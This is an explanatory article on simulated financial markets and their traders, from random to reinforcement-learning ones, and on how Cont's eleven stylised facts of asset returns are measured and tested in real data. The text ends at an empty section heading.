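# Do learning traders make simulated market prices more realistic? Stylised facts as the test

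## What is a simulated market, and who trades in it?

A simulated financial market is a computer program in which software traders send buy and sell orders to a software exchange. The exchange matches the orders using rules like those of a real exchange, and the matched orders set the prices. A researcher can change the traders or the rules, run the market again and see how this affects prices. Economists also call such a program an artificial market or an agent-based model, where an "agent" is a piece of software that acts on its own.

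A simulated share has no real counterpart whose daily price it should match, so researchers usually judge these markets by statistical regularities, such as how often very large price changes occur or whether one turbulent hour tends to follow another. A regularity that appears across many assets and periods is called a stylised fact. *Empirical properties of asset returns* (Cont, 2001) gives the list of eleven that modellers most often use as their test.

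### The order book and the double auction

*Profit equitably* (2021) reports that more than half of the world's financial markets use a limit order book, which is a list of traders' unfilled orders. A limit order to buy (a bid) sets the highest price the buyer will pay, and a limit order to sell (an ask) sets the lowest price the seller will take. The highest bid and the lowest ask are called the best bid and best ask. The gap between them is the spread, and their average is the mid-price. The tick size is the smallest allowed step between prices. A trader who does not want to wait can send a market order, which trades at once at the best price on the other side of the book.

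The Chinese A-share market, which *An Efficient deep learning model to Predict Stock Price Movement* (2025) describes, is a typical case. The exchange fills the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the oldest first. Traders may post or withdraw orders at any time during market hours. Economists call this a continuous double auction. It is "double" because both buyers and sellers name prices, whereas in an auction of paintings only the buyers do.

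Suppose the book for a share holds three bids and three asks, and a market order to buy 250 shares arrives.

| Side | Price | Shares before | Shares after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | $10.05 | 400 | 400 |
| Ask | $10.02 | 150 | 0 |
| Ask | $10.01 | 100 | 0 |
| Bid | $9.99 | 100 | 100 |
| Bid | $9.98 | 200 | 200 |
| Bid | $9.96 | 300 | 300 |

The order takes the 100 shares at $10.01 and then the 150 at $10.02, so the buyer pays $10.016 per share on average. The best ask is now $10.05, and the spread has widened from two cents to six. The mid-price has risen from $10.00 to $10.02, and this two-cent rise is the order's price impact. An order for 50 shares would not have moved the mid-price, because some shares would have remained at $10.01. Price impact also depends on the gaps in the book. If somebody had been offering shares at $10.03, the same 250-share order would have raised the mid-price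 by only one cent. *What really causes large price changes?* gives the general rule that a market order to buy either raises the best ask or leaves it unchanged, and that it moves the price less when limit orders are close together.

Some simulated double auctions don't keep an order book. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, points out that in the best-known early experiment, by Gode and Sunder in 1993, each trade cancelled all outstanding quotes. He also reports a study by Bollerslev and Domowitz in which random traders used books that could hold between one and six orders. With larger books, trade prices were less volatile and the average spread was narrower, even though the traders still acted at random. A comparison between two kinds of trader is therefore hard to interpret unless both trade on the same exchange.

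### Return and volatility

Researchers rarely study prices directly. They study returns. The return over an interval Δt is the change in the logarithm of the price:

r(t) = ln P(t + Δt) − ln P(t)

For small changes, this is almost the same as the percentage change. In the example above, it is ln 10.02 − ln 10.00, or about 0.2%. Logarithms are convenient because the returns of successive intervals add up to the return over the whole period.

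The definition leaves open which price and what kind of interval to use. *Get Real* (Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, 2019) uses the mid-price for P, while *Revisiting Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* (Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues, 2023) uses the price of the last trade. If buyers and sellers alternate, trade prices can jump back and forth between $9.99 and $10.01 while the mid-price stays the same, so the two series can have different statistics. The interval can be measured in clock time or in number of trades ("event time"). In the second paper's data, from late 2018 and early 2019, the median gap between consecutive trades in Microsoft shares was 22 microseconds, and the number of trades in a minute could vary widely.

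Volatility is the size of price changes regardless of direction. Vyetrenko and colleagues compute it as the standard deviation of returns over a period. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues use the absolute or squared return of each interval, which gives a series over time. If a share gains 1% one day and loses 1% the next, its price ends almost where it started, but its volatility, measured by absolute return, was 1% on both days. The distinction between size and direction matters because past returns help very little in predicting the direction of the next return and a good deal in predicting its size.

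### The traders, from random to learning

The simplest simulated trader acts at random. In Gode and Sunder's experiment, each zero-intelligence (ZI) trader quoted a random whole-number price between 1 and 200, with every number equally likely. A "constrained" version could not quote a price at which it would lose money, given its private limit on what the goods were worth. It used no other information and did not learn from experience. Ladley explains that if a pattern appears in a market of traders without strategy, strategy cannot be necessary for it, so the ZI market serves as a baseline for more elaborate ones. The term has since been used more loosely. The ZI traders of Vyetrenko and colleagues receive a noisy estimate of the share's "true" value, which gives patterns in the price another possible source.

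Cliff and Bruten argued that ZI traders were too simple to account for how human markets settle on a price. Their paper *Zero is Not Enough* (1997) introduced the "zero-intelligence-plus" (ZIP) trader, which has a private limit price and a profit margin. A seller with a limit of $10 and a margin of 5% asks for $10.50. The trader adjusts only its margin, using a simple learning rule that raises or lowers it based on the latest quote and whether anybody accepted it. ZIP traders nonetheless earned more than human traders in experiments at IBM's research laboratories, as Cliff recounts in *ZIP60* (2006).

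Chartist and fundamentalist strategies are closer to what real traders describe in interviews. A fundamentalist estimates what a share is worth, buys when the price is below that and sells when it is above, expecting the price to return. A chartist looks for patterns in past prices and, in most simulations, follows the recent trend. Ladley complains that neither strategy is clearly defined, since the modeller has to choose whether the "fundamental" comes from a company's accounts, its dividends, private information or a moving average. In the simplest models each trader always uses the same rule, while in others traders switch when the other rule looks more profitable. The mix of traders can matter more than either rule. Steiglitz and Shapiro (1998), in *Simulating the Madness of Crowds*, got marked price bubbles and crashes when both kinds were present and the experimenters raised the underlying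 equilibrium price.

Reinforcement-learning (RL) traders are the newest of these. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step the program receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward, a number that scores the result. The function that turns observations into actions is called the policy, and is now usually a neural network. Training shifts the policy towards actions that have led to more reward. The aim is to maximise the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. In the common "model-free" form, the program learns by trading in the market many times and needs no description of how the market works.

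Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning in Agent-Based Market Simulation*, built a market of fourteen reinforcement-learning (RL) traders. Four are market makers, which quote a bid and an ask at the same time and aim to profit from the spread. Each observes the last five mid-prices, the top five levels of the book, its own cash and shares, and its share of the orders on offer. It then chooses the size of its two limit orders, the distance between them and how far to shift both up or down. Its reward is profit, minus a penalty for gains and losses that come only from holding shares, minus another for missing a preset share of the orders on offer. The other ten traders are liquidity takers. They observe nearly the same things but can only buy, sell or wait, using market orders of a fixed size, and their reward combines profit with a target for how often to buy and how often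 to sell. One taker has a target of 0.8 for buying and 0.2 for selling, so it earns part of its reward for mostly buying, whatever the price does. By setting such targets, the designer chooses some of what an RL trader learns.

Simulated traders differ in how much they adapt and in what way, so they don't divide cleanly into those that learn and those that don't. A zero-intelligence trader changes nothing, a zero-intelligence-plus (ZIP) trader tunes one number inside a fixed formula, and a reinforcement-learning trader can change the whole mapping from what it observes to what it orders. A trader can also be more sophisticated in one respect but not in another. A chartist with a fixed rule, for example, may look at a longer stretch of prices than a ZIP trader does but learn nothing from it. Lussange and Lazarevich (2019), in *Stock market microstructure inference via multi-agent reinforcement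 learning*, presented an early market in which every trader learns by reinforcement, and wrote that past models had all relied on zero-intelligence agents. That is an overstatement, because the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market had adapting traders in the 1990s and ZIP traders learn too. *Development of an agent-based speculation game for higher reproducibility* (2019) divides simple market models into zero-intelligence and adaptive ones, and by that division ZIP belongs with the reinforcement-learning traders despite its name.

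### What realistic prices are for

Banks and funds want to test a trading strategy before they risk money on it. A pension fund selling a large holding, for instance, will want to know how to split the sale into small orders so that it does not drive down the price. It could replay old market data and let the strategy trade against it, but the recorded prices do not respond to the strategy's trades. *BSE* (Cliff, 2018), which describes the Bristol Stock Exchange simulator, gives the example of a trader who sells ten million shares in a replay, where the next price is the same as if the trader had sold one. RL trading programs also need simulators to practise in.

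Simulated markets are also used to test market rules, because no exchange is likely to let researchers experiment on it while it is open. Vyetrenko and colleagues recount that researchers at Nasdaq simulated a cut in the tick size and found that the spread would widen with some mixtures of traders, although one would expect a finer price grid to narrow it. *Order book regulatory impact on stock market quality* (2023) also studies tick size, using traders that learn by reinforcement.

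Finally, researchers use simulated markets to study what causes the odd patterns in real price series. A historical record does not show whether these patterns come from the exchange's rules, the traders' strategies or the news, but in a simulation a researcher can remove one suspected cause at a time. *Development of an agent-based speculation game for higher reproducibility* calls agent-based simulation almost the only way to analyse how traders' behaviour affects the market as a whole.

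### Three things that "realistic" can mean

Statistical realism means that simulated prices show the same regularities as real ones. *Revisiting Cont's stylized facts for modern stock markets* (Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues, 2025) describes Cont's facts as constraints that a model should be able to reproduce. This kind of realism is the easiest to check, since testing for most of the facts requires only a series of prices.

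Responsiveness means that the market reacts plausibly when something disturbs it, and it is probably the property that matters most to anyone testing a strategy. Yao and colleagues test responsiveness separately from the price statistics. They add a trader that sells heavily every second for five seconds and then stays out of the market for 400. After such a sale in a real market, the price should drop and then partly recover. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, make this behaviour central to their simulator. The impact of a large order grows more and more slowly as the order proceeds, and partly reverses once it is complete.

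Behavioural realism means that simulated traders make decisions the way people do. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) examines this in traders run by large language models by looking at how they switch between trading styles. Behavioural realism is hard to check against real markets because public data rarely show which trader sent which order.

A simulator can have one of these properties without the others. A recording of yesterday's prices has perfect statistical realism but no responsiveness. A market of ZI traders may show several stylised facts, even though real traders don't choose their orders at random.

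Most comparisons between kinds of trader are based on statistical realism. The question is whether traders that learn, especially by reinforcement learning (RL), produce prices that show more of Cont's eleven stylised facts than ZI or ZIP traders do. Researchers disagree. Vyetrenko and colleagues suspected in 2019 that robust simulation might require traders that learn as they go. *Emergence from Emergence* (2025) concluded that learning and differences in the traders' preferences were both indispensable. *Decomposing Financial Market Dynamics via Mechanism Analysis in an Evolutionary Multi-Agent Simulation* (2026) found that evolutionary selection among traders did not improve the match with the stylised facts, even when it rewarded individual traders for realism, but a change to the market's mechanics did. Selection across a population differs from reinforcement learning by each trader,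 so that result does not settle whether RL traders make prices more realistic.

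## What are Cont's eleven stylised facts, and how is each measured?

Cont published his list in the journal *Quantitative Finance* in 2001, in a review of several decades of research on price records. Sewell's *Stylized Facts* reproduces a passage in which Cont admits that the more markets a statement covers, the less precise it tends to be. Most of the facts give only a sign or a rough range, and they may not be enough to tell one statistical model from another.

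Cont still meant the facts as a demanding test. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues quote him as writing that they "should be viewed as constraints" on any random process meant to reproduce the statistics of returns. He added that most models of the time failed to reproduce all of them at once. The Black–Scholes model, the standard starting point for pricing options, treats returns as independent and normally distributed. Safari, Janisch and Lehéricy (2025), in *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years*, say it reproduces only two of the eleven facts, presumably the absence of autocorrelation and, trivially, the approach to a normal distribution.

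Cont did not show all eleven facts for any one asset. He demonstrated some with his own data and took others from earlier papers, which covered different shares, currencies and indices. Modellers who use the list as a checklist for a single simulated price series therefore assume that a single real series would show all eleven.

| No. | Fact | Plain meaning | Usual statistic | Expected value or sign |
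|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Absence of autocorrelation | The direction of one return says almost nothing about the direction of the next | Autocorrelation of returns | About zero beyond roughly 20 minutes |
| 2 | Heavy tails | Very large returns are far more common than under a normal distribution | Excess kurtosis; tail index | Kurtosis above zero; tail index between 2 and 5 |
| 3 | Gain/loss asymmetry | The largest falls are bigger than the largest rises | Skewness, or time needed to gain or lose a set amount | Negative skewness; losses come sooner |
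| 4 | Aggregational Gaussianity | Returns over longer intervals look more like a normal distribution | Excess kurtosis at several intervals | Falls towards zero as the interval grows |
| 5 | Intermittency | Irregular bursts of large returns interrupt calm periods | Fano factor of extreme returns | Above 1 |
| 6 | Volatility clustering | Large returns tend to follow large returns, up or down | Autocorrelation of absolute returns | Positive over several days |
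| 7 | Conditional heavy tails | Tails stay heavy after a correction for changing volatility | Excess kurtosis of corrected returns | Above zero, but lower than for raw returns |
| 8 | Slow decay of autocorrelation in absolute returns | Turbulence leaves a trace for a long time | Power-law exponent β | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 9 | Leverage effect | Volatility rises after prices fall | Correlation of returns with later volatility | Negative |
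| 10 | Volume/volatility correlation | Trading is heavy when prices move a lot | Correlation of volume with absolute returns | Positive |
| 11 | Asymmetry in timescales | Volatility over long intervals predicts volatility over short ones better than the reverse | Difference between two lagged correlations | Negative at short lags |

In the formulas below, r(t) is the log return over an interval Δt, τ is a lag counted in intervals, corr is the ordinary correlation coefficient, and angle brackets ⟨ ⟩ mean an average over time.

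### Memory in the direction and size of returns

Fact 1 concerns the linear autocorrelation of returns:

C(τ) = corr( r(t), r(t + τ) )

If the autocorrelation of returns were clearly positive, traders could profit by buying after every rise, and their buying would soon remove the pattern. *Volatility Clustering in Financial Markets* (Cont, 2005) gives this as the usual explanation for values near zero. Over very short intervals, however, the autocorrelation is negative because trade prices jump between the best bid and the best ask, which economists call the bid-ask bounce. If prices jump at random around an unchanged mid-price, a rise can only be followed by a fall or no change, and the autocorrelation of trade-by-trade returns at lag one is −0.5.

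An autocorrelation estimated from real data is never exactly zero, so the researcher needs a margin for noise. For n independent returns, about 95% of estimates lie within ±1.96/√n, which is ±0.04 for ten years of daily data. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues instead generated 100 artificial price series with independent normal returns and used the range of results from those series as the noise level. Either margin can be too narrow. Cont warns that heavy tails can make sample autocorrelations very inaccurate, and that for some processes they do not converge to the true value however long the sample is.

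Facts 6 and 8 use the same formula with the signs removed:

C_abs(τ) = corr( |r(t)|, |r(t + τ)| )

Volatility clustering means that the autocorrelation of volatility is positive. In the 1990s, Cont and his co-authors found that for five-minute returns on S&P 500 futures, this autocorrelation started above 0.1 and stayed above zero for at least 100 lags, or more than eight hours of trading. Cont refers to "different measures" of volatility, so a careful test uses more than one. Safari and colleagues use three: the standard deviation of returns within a window, a measure based on the gap between the highest and lowest price, and another that also uses opening and closing prices so that a steady trend does not inflate it.

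Fact 8 adds a claim about how this correlation fades:

C_abs(τ) ≈ A τ^(−β), with β between 0.2 and 0.4

With β = 0.3, the correlation halves each time the lag grows tenfold. On logarithmic axes this decay is a straight line with slope −β, and researchers usually estimate β by fitting that line or the original curve. Safari and colleagues set A to 1, which forces their curve through a correlation of 1 at lag one. Real correlations at that lag are far lower, so the fitted β partly reflects the level of the correlation as well as its rate of decay. It may therefore not be comparable with a β from a fit that leaves A free.

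The natural contrast is with exponential decay, which the best-known statistical models of volatility produce. In a GARCH model (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroscedasticity), volatility depends on the previous return and the previous volatility:

r(t) = σ(t) ε(t), σ²(t) = a₀ + a₁ r²(t − 1) + b₁ σ²(t − 1)

Here ε(t) is independent random noise. The autocorrelation of squared returns is multiplied by a₁ + b₁ with each extra step of lag. If that sum is 0.99, the autocorrelation halves every 69 steps. Between lag 69 and lag 690 it falls by a factor of about 500, whereas a power law with β = 0.3 falls only by half.

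It is harder to show that a real series follows a power law. Cont notes in his 2005 paper that a sum of several exponentials can look much the same over the lags a finite sample covers, and so can a market whose statistical properties change during the sample. He doubts that such changes fully explain the pattern, because it is so similar across assets and periods. Katahira, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Development of an agent-based speculation game for higher reproducibility*, point out that some empirical studies favour a logarithmic decay instead.

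### Extreme returns

The most common measure of heavy tails is excess kurtosis:

K(Δt) = ⟨(r − ⟨r⟩)⁴⟩ / σ⁴ − 3

where σ is the standard deviation of returns over the interval Δt. The normal distribution has a ratio of 3, so subtracting 3 makes its excess kurtosis zero. The fourth power gives extreme returns enormous weight. One return ten standard deviations from the mean adds as much to the numerator as 10,000 returns at one standard deviation.

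The tail index α describes the extremes more directly. If the tail follows a power law, then for large x

P(|r| > x) ≈ c x^(−α)

where c is a constant. With α = 3, returns of more than 10% are eight times rarer than returns of more than 5%. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Under a normal distribution the probability falls faster than any power, so no finite α fits. At the other extreme, a power law with α below 2 has infinite variance, and Cont's range of 2 to 5 rules out both cases.

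Researchers often estimate α with the Hill estimator. They sort the absolute returns from largest to smallest, x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ x₃ and so on, choose how many of the largest to use, k, and compute

α̂ = k / [ ln(x₁/xₖ₊₁) + ln(x₂/xₖ₊₁) + … + ln(xₖ/xₖ₊₁) ]

If the five largest absolute returns are 8%, 6%, 5%, 4.5% and 4%, and k is 4, the logarithms of 8/4, 6/4, 5/4 and 4.5/4 add up to 1.44, so the estimate is 4/1.44, or about 2.8. Four returns are far too few in practice, but a large k includes ordinary returns from outside the tail. Repeating the estimate for many values of k shows whether it is stable. To study rises and falls separately, the researcher applies the formula to each side of the distribution.

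Kurtosis is hard to interpret when the tail index α is 4 or less, because the fourth moment of the distribution is then infinite. A finite sample still gives a finite kurtosis, but the number depends on a few of the largest returns and tends to grow with the length of the sample. A simulated series of 50,000 steps and a real series of 2,500 days could therefore differ in kurtosis even if the same process had produced both.

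Testing Fact 4 requires measuring the kurtosis of returns over several intervals, such as one minute, ten minutes and an hour. If returns were independent and had a finite fourth moment, excess kurtosis would fall quickly, from K for a single return to K/n for the sum of n returns. Safari and colleagues also use the Anderson–Darling test, which measures how far the whole distribution is from a normal one and gives extra weight to the tails. They caution that returns may look closer to normal over longer intervals partly because the sample is smaller. Ten years contain about 2,500 daily returns but only 120 monthly ones, and a sample that small can easily miss rare extremes.

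For fact 7, the researcher fits a GARCH model, divides each return by the model's volatility and computes the kurtosis of the resulting series, ε(t) = r(t)/σ(t). The result depends on the correction as well as the returns, so heavy tails that remain may partly reflect a poor correction. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues describe two earlier studies with very different results. Andersen and Bollerslev corrected five-minute returns on the German mark against the dollar for the usual daily pattern of volatility, and kurtosis fell only from 21.5 to 15.8. In the other study, Andersen and co-authors divided the daily returns of large American shares by the volatility they had measured from five-minute returns, and kurtosis fell almost to that of a normal distribution.

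### Bursts and trading volume

Intermittency is the least clearly defined of the eleven. The word comes from physics, where it describes systems, such as turbulent fluids, that switch irregularly between calm and violent states. Many papers only point to a plot of returns as evidence of it. Safari and colleagues found no standard test, so they compared real volatility with two artificial benchmarks: a GARCH process, which they consider intermittent, and an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process (a random process that is pulled back to its average), which they do not.

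Ratliff-Crain and colleagues use a simpler number, the Fano factor. They mark the largest 1% of absolute returns as extreme, count how many fall in each period of fixed length, and divide the variance of the counts by their mean:

F = variance of the count / mean of the count

If extreme returns arrived independently at a constant rate, F would be about 1. Suppose there are three extreme returns in ten half-hours. If each falls in a different half-hour, the mean count is 0.3, the variance is 0.21 and F is 0.7. If all three fall in the same half-hour, the mean is still 0.3, but the variance is 0.81 and F is 2.7. This measure has much in common with volatility clustering, so a model that passes both may not have passed two separate tests.

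Fact 10, the correlation between volume and volatility, is easier to test. The researcher adds up the shares traded in each interval and correlates that total with the interval's absolute return. Clark noticed the relationship in cotton prices in the 1970s. The test requires volume as well as prices. If a simulator's traders always send orders of the same size, volume varies only with the number of trades. In event time, where each interval contains a fixed number of trades, volume doesn't vary at all, so the simulator can't show the correlation.

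### Rises against falls, and the past against the future

The remaining three facts all concern asymmetry. Cont described gain/loss asymmetry as large falls in share prices and indices without equally large rises. For example, Hong and Stein reported in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that nine of the ten biggest one-day moves in the S&P 500 since 1947 were declines.

Researchers often test this fact with skewness:

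S(Δt) = ⟨(r − ⟨r⟩)³⟩ / σ³

Negative skewness is meant to indicate larger losses, but it can also occur when the largest move is a gain. For example, fifty returns of −3%, a hundred of +1.45% and one of +5% have a mean of zero and negative skewness. It is also unclear what evidence Cont had in mind. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues suggest he meant the negative skewness he reported for three futures contracts, but two of those were on currencies, and Cont said that exchange rates lack the asymmetry.

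Katahira and colleagues use another method, "inverse statistics". They fix a return, say 1%, and for each starting time measure how long the price takes to gain or lose that much. An asset with the asymmetry usually reaches the loss sooner. This method compares the speed of gains and losses, whereas Cont's wording is about their size, so a price series could show one asymmetry without the other.

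For the leverage effect, the simplest statistic is the correlation of a return with later volatility:

corr( r(t), |r(t + τ)| ), negative for small positive τ

Bouchaud, Matacz and Potters, in *The leverage effect in financial markets*, use a related function that does not have to lie between −1 and 1:

L(τ) = ⟨ r(t + τ)² r(t) ⟩ / ⟨ r(t)² ⟩²

They computed it for 437 American shares and seven stock indices, using daily data from 1990 to 2000, and found that −A e^(−τ/T) fitted the averages well. For the shares, A was 1.9 and T was 69 days. For the indices, A was 18 and T was about 9 days, so the effect was much stronger but faded faster. They found only noise in the other direction, from volatility to later returns.

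The leverage effect is named after an explanation that may be wrong. When a company's share price falls, its debt becomes larger relative to its equity (its "leverage" rises), which makes its shares riskier. But Black, who first described the effect in 1976, thought it was too large for leverage alone to explain, according to a survey quoted in Sewell's *Relationships Between Stylized Facts*. For single shares, Bouchaud and colleagues propose instead that traders are slow to adjust the size of price moves to a new price. If a $100 share that typically moves $2 a day drops to $90 and keeps moving $2 a day for some weeks, its volatility rises from 2% to 2.2% without any change in behaviour. Their model predicts that L should be close to −2 at the shortest lags, which fits the shares. It cannot account for the indices, for which they suggest the cause is panic when the whole market falls.

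Fact 11 compares volatility at two resolutions. Split each long interval into n short ones with returns r₁ to rₙ. Coarse volatility is the size of the overall move, and fine volatility is the average size of the small moves:

v_c = |r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ|, v_f = (|r₁| + |r₂| + … + |rₙ|) / n

In a five-day week with returns of +1%, −1%, +1%, −1% and 0%, coarse volatility is zero and fine volatility is 0.8%. If the share gains 1% every day, coarse volatility is 5% and fine volatility is only slightly higher than before, at 1%. The researcher then computes

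ρ(τ) = corr( v_c(t + τ), v_f(t) ), D(τ) = ρ(τ) − ρ(−τ)

where τ now counts long intervals. At τ = 1, ρ(τ) relates this week's fine volatility to next week's coarse volatility, and ρ(−τ) relates last week's coarse volatility to this week's fine volatility. Cont's fact says that the second is larger, so D should be negative for lags of one or two. Safari and colleagues test a similar inequality, the Zumbach effect, in which past squared returns are more closely related to future volatility than past volatility is to future squared returns.

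Reversing the order of the price series would change the leverage effect and the asymmetry in timescales, but not autocorrelation or kurtosis. A model can therefore match autocorrelation and kurtosis without reproducing the ways real prices behave differently forwards and backwards in time.

### One cause behind several facts

Several of the eleven can come from a single mechanism, and a small calculation shows how. Suppose that a share's daily returns are always normally distributed with mean zero, but the standard deviation is 1% on 90% of days and 3% on the other 10%. In units of percent squared, the variance is

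0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 3² = 1.8

The fourth moment of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is 3σ⁴, so here it is

3 × (0.9 × 1⁴ + 0.1 × 3⁴) = 27

The excess kurtosis is 27/1.8² − 3, or about 5.3. A normal distribution with the same variance would produce a move of more than 6% about once in 500 years of trading. This share has one about every 220 trading days, even though each day's return comes from a distribution without heavy tails. *The Origin of Fat Tails* (2013) explains heavy tails in real markets the same way, with different levels of market stress in place of the two kinds of day.

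If turbulent days occur independently, the excess kurtosis of ten-day returns is a tenth of 5.3, or about 0.5. The mixture therefore produces both heavy tails and aggregational Gaussianity, but not volatility clustering, because a turbulent day is no more likely after another turbulent day than after a calm one.

Turbulent days could instead come in runs. Suppose a turbulent spell has a 10% chance of ending each day, so that it lasts ten days on average, and calm spells last 90 days on average. Then 10% of days are still turbulent, and the distribution of daily returns is the same as before. But kurtosis falls much more slowly, because a ten-day period is now often entirely calm or mostly turbulent.

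| Interval | Excess kurtosis, independent days | Excess kurtosis, days in runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 10 days | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| 100 days | 0.05 | 0.8 |

The autocorrelation of absolute returns is now 0.23 at lag one and 0.08 at lag ten, so volatility clusters. Extreme returns also bunch together, which is intermittency. The direction of each return is still random, so the autocorrelation of returns stays at zero. Reordering the days has added two stylised facts to the three the mixture already had, without any new assumption about how traders think.

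The calculation also shows that this mechanism does not reproduce fact 8. By lag 50 the autocorrelation of absolute returns has dropped below 0.001, whereas a power law with β = 0.3 that started from the same 0.23 would still be at 0.07. As Cont explained in a 2005 paper, switching between calm and turbulent periods produces long memory only if the lengths of the periods are heavy-tailed. In the example they are not, and fewer than one turbulent period in 30,000 lasts 100 days.

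Even the heavy tails are only partly reproduced. Excess kurtosis is well above zero, but the far tail is that of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3%, so there is no finite tail index. Dividing each return by that day's true standard deviation would leave a normal series, which contradicts fact 7. A GARCH model, however, estimates the standard deviation from past returns alone, so it would probably leave some excess kurtosis. Gains and losses are symmetric, and the series has the same statistics backwards as forwards, so facts 3, 9 and 11 are absent. The example has no trading volume, but if more shares changed hands on turbulent days, fact 10 would hold.

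Gain/loss asymmetry and the leverage effect also overlap. Bouchaud and colleagues note that the leverage effect makes returns negatively skewed. If volatility rises after a fall, further large moves are more likely to follow a bad day than a good one, and some of them will deepen the loss. Over a week or a month, large losses are then larger than large gains, even if daily returns are symmetric.

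## Which facts are easy to find in real data, and which are hard to detect?

Modellers who expect a single simulated price series to show all eleven facts need to know whether a single real series does. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues seem to have been the first to check, testing all eleven on the thirty shares of the Dow Jones Industrial Average. They found clear evidence for eight and no support for gain/loss asymmetry, the leverage effect or the asymmetry in timescales. The fullest earlier test they could find, by Chakraborti and co-authors, had shown the same eight in a single French share.

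### Eleven tests on thirty shares

The data contain every reported trade in those shares over the 103 trading days from 18 October 2018 to 19 March 2019. Trading had become much faster since the studies behind Cont's list. The median gap between trades in a Dow share fell from about 23 seconds in the mid-1990s to under a thousandth of a second by 2018.

Ratliff-Crain and colleagues used only data from regular trading hours and left out overnight returns. They ran each test in clock time, mostly with one-minute returns, and again in event time, with one return per trade. They accepted a fact if the results were consistent across the thirty shares and distinguishable from white noise. For the noise comparison, they simulated 100 series, each covering 103 days with 250,000 trades a day.

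| Fact | Clock time | Event time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Absence of autocorrelation | Yes: close to noise after about eight minutes | Yes: −0.35 to −0.5 at the first lag, but under 0.05 in size after the second |
| 2. Heavy tails | Yes: one-minute kurtosis from 10 to over 1,000 | Yes: single-trade kurtosis from 1,000 to over a million |
| 3. Gain/loss asymmetry | No: skewness differs in sign between shares | No: the same |
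| 4. Aggregational Gaussianity | Yes: kurtosis lower at 60 minutes than at one | Yes: kurtosis below 10 for every share at 2,500 trades |
| 5. Intermittency | Yes: Fano factors from 2.6 to 4.7 | Yes: Fano factors from 27 to 60 |
| 6. Volatility clustering | Yes: above noise for over 100 lags in most shares | Yes: autocorrelation starts above 0.1 |
| 7. Conditional heavy tails | Yes: some excess kurtosis survives correction at short intervals | Yes: the same |
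| 8. Slow decay | Yes: slower than exponential | Yes: the same, with a possible cut-off in some shares |
| 9. Leverage effect | No: sign differs between shares | No: the same |
| 10. Volume/volatility correlation | Yes: positive for every share | No: weak, and sign differs between shares |
| 11. Asymmetry in timescales | No: expected sign at the first lag, but within noise | No: sign differs between shares |

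The noise benchmark suits some shares better than others. Apple averaged 253,000 trades a day, but Travelers, an insurer, averaged only 17,000. In event time, the Travelers series is about a fifteenth as long as the simulated ones, so chance correlations in it are nearly four times as large. Simulated normal returns also lack the heavy tails and volatility clustering that make correlations in real data noisier. The benchmark therefore probably understates the noise, and the agreement among thirty shares is more trustworthy than the comparison with the benchmark.

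The data passed the intermittency test by a wide margin, with every Fano factor well above 1. Johnson & Johnson had the highest one-minute value, 4.7. Its busiest day had six times its daily average number of trades, so one event may account for much of that figure.

Ratliff-Crain and colleagues accepted the absence of autocorrelation as a stylised fact, even though correlations in event time still lay outside the noise band after the second lag. They did so because those correlations were tiny and their signs varied by share and lag. The noise band is very narrow for series with millions of trades, so even tiny correlations can fall outside it.

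### Minutes or trades

Event time removes one source of turbulence, the changing pace of trading, because it spreads a busy minute's trades over many intervals instead of the single interval they occupy in clock time.

The link between volume and volatility disappeared when Ratliff-Crain and colleagues measured both over single trades or blocks of 100 trades instead of clock time. The number of shares still varied between intervals, but it had no consistent relation to the size of the price change. In clock time, the number of trades was about as closely related to volatility as the number of shares was. Prices seem to move more in busy minutes mainly because those minutes contain more trades, not because the trades are larger. This probably explains why the link disappears when every interval contains the same number of trades.

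Kurtosis also falls more smoothly in event time. But 2,500 trades take about four minutes in Apple and almost an hour in Travelers, so comparing stocks in event time mixes very different horizons.

Many simulations advance one order or one trade at a time. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues consider the resulting series closer to event time, in which only seven of the facts held. A simulator whose volume and volatility are unrelated from trade to trade may therefore be behaving like a real market.

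### The leverage effect is too small to see in one share

Bouchaud and colleagues did find the leverage effect in daily data, but they averaged over hundreds of American shares because their raw results were "rather noisy". They obtained similar curves from 500 European and 300 Japanese shares. Their numbers can be turned into an ordinary correlation, which shows why they had to average. If returns have standard deviation σ and excess kurtosis K, then

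corr( r(t), r²(t + τ) ) = L(τ) σ / √(K + 2)

where L is their leverage function. For a share, L starts near −1.9. With a typical daily σ of 2% and a kurtosis of 5, the correlation is only −0.014, while ten years of daily returns leave a margin of noise of ±0.04. For an index, L starts near −18, and the effect is large enough to see in one series.

| Data | Expected correlation | 95% margin of noise |
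|---|---|---|
| One share, ten years of daily returns | −0.014 | ±0.04 |
| One index, ten years of daily returns (σ = 1%, K = 5) | −0.07 | ±0.04 |
| One share, 103 days of one-minute returns (σ = 0.1%, K = 10) | −0.0006 | ±0.01 |

The last row assumes that L is about −2 for one-minute returns too, as Bouchaud and colleagues' explanation of the effect in single shares would imply. If so, detecting the effect in one share would take more than a century of one-minute data. We would expect the mixed signs that Ratliff-Crain and colleagues found whether or not the leverage effect exists, so they are hardly evidence against it.

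Studies that pool many shares are consistent with this. Chicheportiche and Bouchaud (2012), in *The fine-structure of volatility feedback I*, combined daily returns on 280 American shares from 2000 to 2009, after dividing each return by that day's market-wide volatility. They found a weak but statistically significant leverage effect. Blanc, Donier and Bouchaud (2015), in *Quadratic Hawkes processes for financial prices*, used five-minute returns on 133 shares from the same decade. They could not distinguish the intraday effect from noise, even after pooling all the shares.

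### Thirty weak signals of the same sign

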